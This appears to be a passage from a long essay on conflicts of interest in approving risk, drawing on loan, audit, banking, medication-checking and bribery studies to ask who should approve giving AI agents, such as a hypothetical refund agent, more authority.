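Greed may be only part of why the loan officers approved too much. The 2013 draft of the loan study describes them as exploiting the bonus scheme, and some of its evidence fits that description. An extra loan late in the month tended to earn a larger bonus, and officers on the new pay were 2.9 percentage points more likely to approve applications in the second half of the month than in the first. The comparison group didn't show this pattern. The later versions put more weight on officers overlooking unfavourable information that wasn't in the paperwork, such as a bad impression from the interview.

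An officer could overlook such things without meaning to. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, make this argument about auditors. A company pays its auditor and can hire a different one later. The auditor may also want to sell the company other services, and individual auditors sometimes go on to work for their clients. Moore and colleagues argue that these ties bias auditors' judgment, mostly without any conscious decision to cheat. People who want to reach a conclusion readily accept evidence for it, look harder for flaws in evidence against it, and sincerely believe they have been objective.

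Moore and colleagues call the gradual version of this process "moral seduction". An auditor lets a doubtful figure pass one year because it is small. The next year, objecting to a slightly larger one would mean admitting the earlier decision was wrong. After several years, the auditor may approve accounts that a newcomer would reject at once. The article bases its theory on psychological research and doesn't measure how many real audit failures happened this way, but it explains why honest professionals might need protection from conflicts of interest as much as dishonest ones do.

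The model above assumed that the head of customer service knew the true risk and applied the wrong cut-off. Unconscious bias adds an error in the estimate of the risk itself. Suppose the true chance of the fraud is 20%, but the head estimates it at 8% after dwelling on the agent's successes. The head could then loyally apply the company's own 10% cut-off and still approve a grant that costs the company $40,000 on average. Telling the head to put the company first or threatening to punish dishonesty wouldn't help, because the head already puts the company first and believes the estimate.

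Authority can also grow in small steps. The retailer might raise the limit from $50 to $100, then $200, then $500, with no major fraud in the quarter after each increase. Each such quarter is only weak evidence that the agent is safe, though the head would naturally find it reassuring. If the chance of a major fraud is 20% a year, twice the company's cut-off, and is spread evenly over the year, about 95% of quarters will pass without one, compared with 100% if there were no risk.

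### JPMorgan's risk limits in 2012

In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of spare deposits. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs the events. A trading limit resembles an AI agent's spending limit because both allow many later risks to be taken without further approval.

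One of the bank's main limits was on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day, excluding the very worst days. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, agreed to raise the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to the request, the office would soon have a better way of calculating the risk, which would lower the estimate.

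Neither Hogan nor Dimon traded the portfolio. Hogan reported to Dimon, and Dimon reported to the board. The arrangement looked sound on paper, since two senior people outside the office approved a small, temporary increase. The events can be explained without assuming that either man approved it for personal gain.

The temporary limit expired on schedule, but it no longer mattered because the new calculation had taken effect in late January and cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The trades had not become safer. An analyst inside the office had developed the new model, and a separate review group at the bank had approved it. JPMorgan's own investigation later found errors in the model's spreadsheets, including one that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May.

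The lower figure gave the traders room to expand the portfolio, and its face value rose from about $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. The office also exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. The subcommittee found that managers mostly ignored these breaches or ended them by raising the limit. According to JPMorgan's investigation, some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough of the business to challenge it.

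The people who wanted a higher limit therefore didn't need the power to approve it. They provided both the argument for raising it and the method of measuring whether they were within it. The head of customer service could do the same, with no dishonest intent, by counting a refund as mistaken only when a customer complains about it. Customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed, so the agent's error rate would look low at any limit.

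This is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster. Banks sometimes raise limits temporarily without harm, and we can't infer from this case how often such decisions go wrong.

### The beneficiary knows the work best

One objection is that the head of customer service understands refunds better than anyone else who might decide. The head knows which products break in the post, which excuses fraudsters use and how long honest customers will wait. A finance director who has never handled a complaint might also do harm, by refusing good proposals out of ignorance.

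The objection is sometimes correct. Suppose that in the invented example half of all proposals carry a 2% risk and the other half a 30% risk, and that the head can tell them apart but the finance director can't. The head approves both kinds, since both are below the head's 50% cut-off, and the company loses $24,000 per proposal on average. The finance director knows only the average risk of 16%, which is above the company's 10% cut-off, and refuses everything, so the company neither gains nor loses. The head's knowledge doesn't help the company because it never changes the head's decision.

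Now suppose the dangerous proposals carry a 60% risk. The head refuses these and approves the safe ones, so the company gains $16,000 per proposal on average. The uninformed finance director still refuses everything, so the company does better to let the head decide, despite the conflict of interest.

But in both cases the company would gain $16,000 per proposal if someone with the head's knowledge applied the company's cut-off. So the beneficiary's knowledge is a good reason to hear them at length, but it doesn't settle who should decide. The finance director can ask the head to explain the work, but the head will still have a stake in it.

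It is hard for the finance director to get the head's knowledge undistorted. The bank's loan officers knew their applicants better than anyone else did, but their ratings stopped predicting defaults once their pay depended on volume. The head's description of ordinary refunds is probably reliable, because the finance director can check much of it, but the head's estimate of the risk deserves less trust. To check that estimate, the finance director could pick a random sample of past claims between $50 and $500, have the agent decide them without paying anyone, and ask investigators from outside the department to review its decisions.

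## What an independent approver changes

An independent approver gains nothing from giving an agent more authority, and doesn't depend on anyone who does gain for pay, appraisal or appointment. The retailer's finance director might qualify if quicker refunds don't affect the director's bonus and the head of customer service has no influence over the director's career. Such an approver has no reason to accept a 30% risk that the company should refuse. But the director still needs somebody to report the risk, and enough power to refuse. Researchers have measured the effects of greater independence in a European bank's mortgage lending and in pollution audits of Indian factories.

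### Why organisations separate proposals from approvals

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided decisions into four steps: proposing, approving, carrying out and monitoring. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and monitoring "decision control". They argued that organisations should give decision management and decision control to different people when those who manage a decision don't bear most of its financial effects.

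If a corner shop's agent pays a fraudulent refund, the owner bears most of the loss, so the owner can sensibly set the agent's limit alone. The retailer's head of customer service bears only 2% of a loss. By Fama and Jensen's argument, the head could propose the $500 limit and run the agent, but someone else would approve the limit and judge how well it worked.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), asked how an organisation should collect the arguments for and against a decision. Suppose the retailer asks one analyst to look for the benefits and dangers of a higher limit, and can reward the analyst only according to what the retailer decides. Strong evidence on both sides may leave the limit unchanged, as would no evidence at all, so the retailer can't tell from the result whether the analyst did the work. An analyst who would earn more from a change also has a reason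 to hide the evidence against it. Dewatripont and Tirole showed that an organisation can do better by hiring two people with opposite goals and rewarding each for winning. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, compares this to a criminal court, with its prosecutor and defence lawyer, and to the Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint.

The theory has to be applied carefully when one of the advocates also has a veto. If the head of customer service and the security officer must both agree, the retailer refuses every grant above the officer's 2% cut-off, including those between 2% and 10% that it should approve. The more reluctant person decides, so the two biases don't average out. The retailer could avoid this by having both argue their cases to the finance director, who then decides. It could also let the security officer decide but discourage excessive refusals,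 roughly as Berg's bank did.

### Mortgages that needed a risk manager's approval

Berg analysed 76,372 mortgage applications that a large European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank's loan officers earned more when they lent more, like the American officers in Agarwal and Ben-David's pilot. Its risk managers earned a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They received documents such as income statements and house appraisals electronically, and questioned the loan officer by email or telephone.

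The bank's software scored each application from 1 (best) to 12, using facts such as income and credit history, and calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. A loan officer could approve safer combinations of the two alone, but riskier ones needed a risk manager's approval, and the bank rejected the worst scores outright. Until April 2009, only loans larger than the home's value went to a risk manager. In May 2009 the bank widened the rule to include loans for 90% to 100% of the home's value with scores of 6 to 8, and loans for 72% to 90% with a score of 8.

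Defaults fell across the bank after May 2009 as the economy improved. To separate out the risk managers' effect, Berg compared the fall among loans that newly needed a risk manager with the fall among loans whose treatment hadn't changed. The new requirement cut the odds of a default within two years by almost 60%. Default rates in both groups had been roughly flat beforehand, and the extra fall came suddenly, around the month the rule changed.

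Berg also compared loans on either side of the threshold. After the change, a loan officer acting alone could approve a loan for 95% of a home's value if the borrower's score was 5, but a score of 6 required a risk manager's involvement. Borrowers with a 6 would be expected to default slightly more often, but about 2.5% of them defaulted, compared with 4.4% of those with a 5. There was no such drop before May 2009, when loan officers could approve both. After adjusting for how risk normally changes with the score, Berg estimated that a risk manager's involvement cut the odds of default by about two-thirds. The journal version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), concludes from the two methods that defaults fell by more than half.

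These risk managers improved on the score, even though psychologists have often found that statistical formulas predict better than experts. For example, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed repairs, but their application left out the cost of the repairs, which they couldn't have afforded. The risk manager rejected the loan, having a reason to look for a problem that a loan officer had a reason to overlook.

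The risk managers achieved this while accepting about 80% of the applications that reached them. Refusing a fifth can be enough to halve the default rate if the refused applications are much riskier than the rest. Suppose 100 applications would have led to five defaults. If the risk managers refuse 20 and the other 80 default at half the original rate, two defaults remain, so the 20 refused applications contained the other three. The risk managers would have picked out the bad loans well but far from perfectly, since 17 of the 20 refused applicants would have repaid. Loan officers may also have contributed to the real fall by dropping weak applications that they expected a risk manager to refuse.

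Turning away good borrowers costs money too, but Berg's rough calculation suggests that the refused loans would have lost the bank money on average, because it earned only about 1% a year on a typical loan. The risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which limited how cautious they could be. The retailer could make a similar agreement with its security officer, but a fixed share would be risky if the officer saw only four requests a year, because all four might be bad.

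Berg's result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the risk managers' incentives. The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, so the risk managers probably weren't mainly catching beginners' mistakes. But the study has no group in which a second loan officer, also paid by volume, reviewed the application, so we can't rule out that any careful second reader would have prevented some of the defaults.

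In the American pilot, defaults rose even though branch managers approved each loan. Unlike the branch managers, the European risk managers worked outside the branch and decided alone. Perhaps working outside the branch made them harder to persuade, but the two banks differ in many other ways.

### Auditors whom the factories didn't choose

The retailer can put someone outside customer service in charge of approvals and still let the department choose or pay that person. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories chose and paid their own auditors. Since 1996, certain factories there have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times and measures the pollution.

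The auditors faced strict rules on paper. They needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

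In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

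Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the repeated measurements showed that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. The factories then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

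Duflo and colleagues found that the audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at factories in the new system than at those that had hired them. The same firm could be fairly reliable for one factory and unreliable for another, depending on who had chosen it and who was paying, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

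The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If a factory can choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats a fifth of the measurements. If nobody repeats them, a randomly assigned auditor can take a bribe, and an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work will skip it. Non-randomized evidence suggests that the extra pay for accuracy helped in the second year. A company that changes only whom its approvers report to therefore has no grounds to expect an 80% improvement.

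False reporting also continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of the soot and dust readings just below the limit, but the repeated measurements found only 14% there.

Increasing inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer account of the project, gives preliminary results from a second experiment, in which retired officials roughly doubled government inspections from two to four a year. They reported more violations, but the factories didn't pollute significantly less. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any punishment.

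A pollution reading is easier to check than a decision about an AI agent, because the engineering colleges could measure the same chimney again ten days later, while nobody can measure next year's fraud in advance. The retailer can still copy some of the design. It could pay for approvals out of a central budget, stop the head of customer service from choosing the approver, and have another qualified person decide a random fifth of the requests without seeing the first decision. If the two often disagreed, the retailer would at least know that somebody's judgement needs examining.

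### How a requester can get around an independent approver

Rules that send only risky requests to an independent approver depend on someone measuring the risk. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost 250,000 loan applications at a bank that calculated its ratings only from facts such as income, not the loan officer's opinion. Many loan officers paid by volume manipulated the ratings anyway, and low performers did it more towards the end of the year. The volume incentives reduced the bank's return on equity, its profit relative to the owners' investment, by 1.5 percentage points.

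At the bank with the risk managers, the software kept the loan officers' original entries as well as their final ones, so Berg could see when an officer had changed the figures on an application that would otherwise have needed a risk manager. Officers did evade review this way, but correcting for it reduced the estimated benefit of risk managers only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points fewer defaults in a comparable calculation.

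The head of customer service would find a threshold even easier to avoid. If limits of $500 or more go to the finance director, the head can ask for $499. The head can also request two agents that may each refund $300 on the same order, or describe refunds as reversible because the company could in principle ask for the money back. Someone outside the department should check the facts that determine which route a request takes, and the request system should keep every version of the form.

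Adding an approver can also make the information the requester provides less accurate. Berg cites research by Brown and colleagues, who found that loan officers inflated their own subjective assessments when their bank introduced internal risk controls. The head of customer service has little reason to exaggerate the agent's reliability in a private note, but has a strong reason to do so in a request to a finance director who will refuse any agent with an error rate above 2%.

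An approver who gains nothing from giving an agent more authority may still report to someone who does. Suppose the chief operating officer sets the speed targets for customer service and also appraises the security officer. The security officer gains nothing from quicker refunds but may lose a promotion by blocking them. Some of JPMorgan's risk managers felt a similar dependence on the business they were meant to challenge. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors before the accounting scandals that destroyed both companies. A company can learn more about an approver's independence by asking who could dismiss them and whether they have refused anything important lately than by looking at an organisation chart.

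An approver who doesn't understand a request can also lose their independence. The risk manager who rejected the old house could find the missing repair costs because the documents showed the building's condition. But a finance director would probably not realise that a rule allowing everything after "devbox run" also lets a coding agent delete its working directory. If the director relies on the requesting team to explain the rule, the team has in effect approved its own request. The director needs advice from an engineer who understands the software and doesn't report to the team.

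Approvers can also acquire a stake through their own past decisions, as Moore and colleagues argued about auditors. Berg describes research by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, who found that rotating loan officers helped because an officer who had handled a borrower for years was reluctant to report bad news about that borrower. A finance director who approved the increases to $100 and $200 may be similarly reluctant to acknowledge evidence against an increase to $500. The retailer could give the third request to someone else, but that person would lack the director's knowledge of the agent.

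### Official rules on outside review

Governments already ask some organisations to have people outside a team review that team's models or AI systems. The rules differ in how independent the reviewer must be and in what happens when a system later gains more authority.

US banks have the longest experience of this, because they have used statistical models to set prices and judge borrowers for decades. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their main guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts with the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. This definition covers most of the weaknesses described above, because it includes knowledge and power as well as independence.

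The 2011 guidance that it replaced was stricter about conflicts of interest, and called for models to be validated by people who generally had no stake in whether they passed. The new text warns banks that model developers and validators can have conflicting incentives, but it treats the rigour of a review as more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That is partly reasonable, since a separate department can do a poor review. But the loan officers and the Gujarat auditors were mostly competent, and their incentives still damaged their work, so a bank can't assume that someone who benefits from the result will apply a rigorous method properly.

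The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a separate framework for its examiners. It covers ordinary AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". The OCC suggests that banks apply stronger controls, including more independent validation, where an agent's mistakes would do more harm. It notes that a simple agent with permission to make payments can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This matches the distinction between capability and authority, and would put the refund agent in a higher class than its modest abilities alone would.

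An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets minimum practices for US government agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI, broadly those that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the memorandum as enacted. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, published a government text that appears to be a version of the memorandum, from a freedom-of-information release. Under that text, the duties of each agency's Chief AI Officer include setting up an independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk.

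The Chief AI Officer may be poorly placed to oversee this process. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memorandum describes these officials as "change agents and AI advocates". Their job is to promote AI across their agencies and also to reduce the risks of high-impact uses. They can also waive the minimum practices, according to the law firm Wiley in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. So one person may have to promote a system, arrange its review and excuse it from the rules. The agency must publish each waiver and report it to OMB, so outsiders can object, though perhaps only after the agency has started using the system.

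The US Department of Defense uses more senior approvers. Its January 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development. The vice chairman and two under secretaries, one of them different, must approve the weapons again before the armed forces field them. The approvers are all outside the team that builds the weapon, but they work for the department that wants it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

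The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies to the companies that make the models. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, calls for a company to divide responsibility for severe risks among different people. Some manage the risks, others support and monitor that work, a board committee or similar body oversees it, and internal or external auditors provide assurance. This is close to Fama and Jensen's division, although the company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

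| Rules | Do they cover later increases in authority? | Are they binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Partly: a bank should consider further analysis when it uses a model for something new, but AI agents are outside the scope | No |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Yes: a bank may reassess an agent after a material change | No, it guides examiners |
| OMB memorandum, April 2025 | Partly: impact assessments continue throughout the system's use | Yes for federal agencies, with waivers |
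| Defense directive, January 2023 | Yes: a new review if the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially | Yes inside the department, with waivers |
| EU code, July 2025 | Yes: an updated assessment after a material change, such as access to new tools | No, companies choose whether to sign |

The bank framework leaves most of the details to the banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a bank may require approval at important stages of an agent's life, and may record which systems an agent can reach and what it may do there. For federal agencies, the National Law Review describes impact assessments before and during use. According to FairNow, a company that sells AI compliance software, these assessments include a schedule for reassessment and an independent review. A scheduled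 reassessment might come months after an agency gives its agent a new permission.

Most of these rules depend on somebody noticing that a change is "material" or "substantial". The team that wants the change usually knows about it first and benefits if nobody else considers it important. At a bank using the retailer's refund agent, the customer service team could describe the increase from $50 to $500 as a settings adjustment, since the model, tools and purpose would stay the same. A fixed dollar amount or a list of permissions that always trigger a review would leave less room for argument, though teams would then have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

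### Who approves the developers?

AI developers face the same conflict on a larger scale. They decide whether a new model is safe enough to sell, what tools to build for it and how often it asks for permission by default. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it gave agents more autonomy on many customers' computers at once. Developers earn more if people use their agents for more work, while customers and strangers bear much of the damage if something goes wrong. The earlier inequality implies that developers will tend to accept more risk than society should.

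A company can separate the people who build a model from those who approve its release, as the EU code suggests. That helps when a research team wants to launch its own work, but it helps less with the interests of the company as a whole, because the safety team's salaries and the board members' shares still depend on the company doing well. Only someone outside the company can be independent of its success.

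In the United States, outside approval remains limited. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August on a new government process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. Many of its details are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how independent it is. In September the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

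Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a stricter arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his proposal, the law would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This wait would delay a grant of authority, because the rule concerns what a company may let its model do as well as how capable the model is. Amodei opposes a general pause.

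According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means companies bending regulation to their own advantage. The charge is worth taking seriously because the rules would apply to Anthropic, and a large developer can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Amodei could therefore benefit from the plan, so lawmakers should check his account of its benefits with people who have no stake in it.

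But Amodei's interest in the plan doesn't make the present arrangement safer. If Congress rejects the plan because a developer proposed it, developers will go on approving their own models. Lawmakers could instead change the parts that favour large companies, for example by exempting small developers whose models fall well below the leading ones.

Whoever sets up an independent approver would have to decide who chooses and pays the testers. A developer that can pick its own evaluator from several competing firms has the same power over it that factories in Gujarat had over the pollution auditors they hired. A public body could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a fee on all developers and have a second group repeat some of the tests. This would be harder than checking factory chimneys, because far fewer people can test an advanced model, and many of them have worked for, or hope to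 work for, the companies that make such models.

The government may not be a neutral approver either. The White House fact sheet on federal AI use lists "America's global dominance in AI innovation" as a policy aim. An official who answers to a president with that aim has a reason to let training continue. Leaders of an agency with the power to block training would be freer to use it if the president couldn't easily dismiss them.

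## When a second signature helps

Many organisations don't let one person make an important change alone. At the retailer, such a rule would stop the head of customer service from raising the refund agent's limit to $500 without somebody else's consent. Amazon promised a similar rule, peer review, after the Kiro outage. The protection such a rule gives depends on what the second person checks, what that person gains, and whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

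### How two-person approval works

Suppose the retailer requires two approvals for any change to the agent's limit. The head of customer service files a request that states the new limit, the reason and an expiry date. The request system locks the text and sends it to the finance director and the fraud manager, who each record a decision without seeing the other's. If both consent, the software sets the limit they approved, and if either refuses, the limit stays at $50. Any edit cancels both approvals, so the head can't collect two signatures for a $200 limit and then change the figure to $500.

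Banks use a simpler arrangement called maker-checker. One employee (the maker) enters a payment, and another (the checker) compares it with the customer's instructions and releases it. This works well against mistyped account numbers and invented payments. It protects less when the maker personally wants what the request is for. The head's signature on their own request gives no information about the risk, so a company that counts it as one of two signatures has only one approval.

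The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule prevents a lone officer from launching a missile, but it doesn't apply to the decision to launch, which the president can make without anyone else's consent. A company can accidentally create the same arrangement if it requires two engineers to change an AI agent's settings but lets one manager decide what those settings should be.

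The US standards agency, NIST, includes "dual authorization" in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under this control, an organisation chooses which privileged commands or other actions need approval from two authorised people, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder, and to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when protecting public safety or the environment requires an immediate response. The retailer could handle emergencies by letting any one manager lower the agent's limit but requiring two to raise it.

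NIST treats separation of duties as a different control. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* explains that it includes making sure the security staff who administer access don't also administer audits. At the retailer, the finance director could judge whether the savings justify the fraud risk, while an engineer confirms that the software applies the $500 limit to a whole order, not to each item. They would catch different mistakes, but only one person would be looking for each, so if the engineer missed a flaw in the software, the finance director probably wouldn't find it. When two people make the same check, the second might catch what the first missed.

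### What the second approver adds and costs

Suppose two approvers make the same check, and each wrongly passes a bad request with probability q. If their errors are independent, both pass it with probability q². But two approvers often make the same mistake, because they have read the same misleading form or had the same training. The correlation r measures this. It is 0 if one approver's error makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they always err together. Both then pass a bad request with probability

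q² + r·q(1 − q).

This follows from scoring each approver's decision as 1 if the approver passes the bad request and 0 otherwise. Each score has variance q(1 − q). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both approvers err minus q², and it also equals their correlation times the variance.

Approvers also refuse good requests by mistake. If each does so 10% of the time, two independent approvers will both accept 81% of good requests (0.9 × 0.9), and at least one will refuse the other 19%. The table uses q = 0.2 for bad requests and assumes the same correlation for both kinds of error.

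| Approvers | Bad requests passed | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 10% |
| Two, r = 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two, r = 1 | 20% | 10% |

Whether a second signature is worthwhile depends on how many requests are bad. In the earlier example, a proposal with a 2% risk of fraud was worth $32,000 to the retailer on average, and one with a 30% risk cost it $80,000. Suppose 80 of 100 requests carry the 2% risk and the other 20 carry the 30% risk. A second, independent approver would stop 3.2 more bad requests, saving $256,000, but would also refuse 7.2 more good ones, losing about $230,000. The gain is about $256 per request, and a few hours of a director's time could cost that much. If half the requests were bad, the gain would be almost $5,000 per request.

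At r = 0.5 the second approver prevents half as many bad grants and blocks half as many good ones, so the net gain is also halved, but the review takes just as much of the approver's time. A company with many similar approvers may therefore gain little from requiring a second signature.

The formula assumes that each person is as careful in a pair as alone. Studies of hospitals suggest otherwise.

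### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. Neither nurse gains from a wrong dose, so studies of these checks show what a second person adds when there is no conflict of interest.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, working in pairs, gave medicines in simulations that contained deliberate errors. Each pair tried both single checking and independent double-checking, in which each nurse separately checks details such as the drug and the dose. Double checks caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single checks.

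Adding a second nurse reduced missed errors, but by much less than it would have if the two checks were independent. A nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two independent nurses should both have missed about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5.

Correlated errors are only part of the explanation. Some nurses also became less careful when working in pairs, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. Double-checking did not significantly benefit them, but it raised detection among experienced nurses from 63% to 83%. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

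On hospital wards, double checks are seldom independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 doses, but only 36 of those got an independent one. In over 92% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the answer to expect. Where policy required double-checking, the researchers found no significant association between the checks and errors. Where it was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that nurses chose to double-check. The nurses may have checked more carefully when they saw a reason to, but those who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in general. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

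Other results are just as mixed. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check drugs that had previously needed two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to show that the change was safe, but they give no evidence that the second nurse had been preventing many errors.

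How much a second check helps also depends on the kind of error. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested emergency and critical-care nurses in a simulation. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, single checks caught a wrong vial 54% of the time and double checks caught it every time. Double checks still missed most dosing errors, catching 33% compared with 9% for single checks. Both improvements are larger than the formula predicts for independent nurses, so a pair can sometimes do better than two people checking separately.

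Pfeiffer (2020) makes a distinction that helps explain the gap. A check compares information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label, while noticing that the prescription itself is wrong takes critical thinking. A second person at the retailer could easily see that someone had typed $5,000 when the approved request was for $500. Noticing that $500 is too high is more like catching the dosing error, and a second signature may help much less with that.

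### Bribery experiments

The nurses wanted to avoid mistakes, but two people who approve a grant may both benefit from a bad decision. The usual argument for still requiring two people is that collusion is "much less likely" than one person misbehaving alone, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* puts it. Economists, who call the two-person rule the four-eyes principle, have tested this argument in laboratory games about bribery.

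In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) ran such a game with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled, to an official. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or pay 4 units to do the briber a favour worth 16. The favour cost outsiders 24 units, taken from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

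Schikora found more corruption when two officials made the decision, each with a veto, than when one official decided alone. With one official, 25% of the possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full tripled bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. Corruption should have fallen if the two officials had decided independently and behaved as officials did alone.

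Correlated errors can't produce this result. Even at r = 1, two people with vetoes would approve a deal only as often as one person alone, so being in a pair must have changed how the officials behaved. In Schikora's experiment, the officials voted separately, saw each other's votes if they disagreed, voted again, and could then exchange messages for a minute before a final vote. When each received the full bribe, both voted for the corrupt deal in the first round in about 24% of cases, close to the rate for single officials. They disagreed at first in another 32%, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, although either official could have stopped it.

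The messages were mostly about money. About 12% of the 132 statements mentioned the harm to others, while 39% argued for cooperating with the briber to keep the payments coming. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at working out a profitable long-term strategy. They returned the favour more often for large bribes and somewhat less often for small ones, which encouraged the briber to pay more.

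*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups behaved more corruptly than individuals in both China and Germany, whether they were offering bribes or taking them. German women were the exception, and behaved less corruptly in groups.

Communication may be the reason. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, had pairs of officials decide whether to accept bribes, with or without a 30-second chat. Without the chat, each official accepted 50% of bribes and both accepted in 25% of cases, exactly the rate expected if they decided independently. With the chat, each official accepted 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases, which raises r in the formula from 0 to about 0.56. This was a student's seminar paper with 177 participants, who received snacks instead of the money in the game,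 so it is weaker evidence than the other experiments. But it shows how two signers can become a much less useful check together even though neither seems more lenient.

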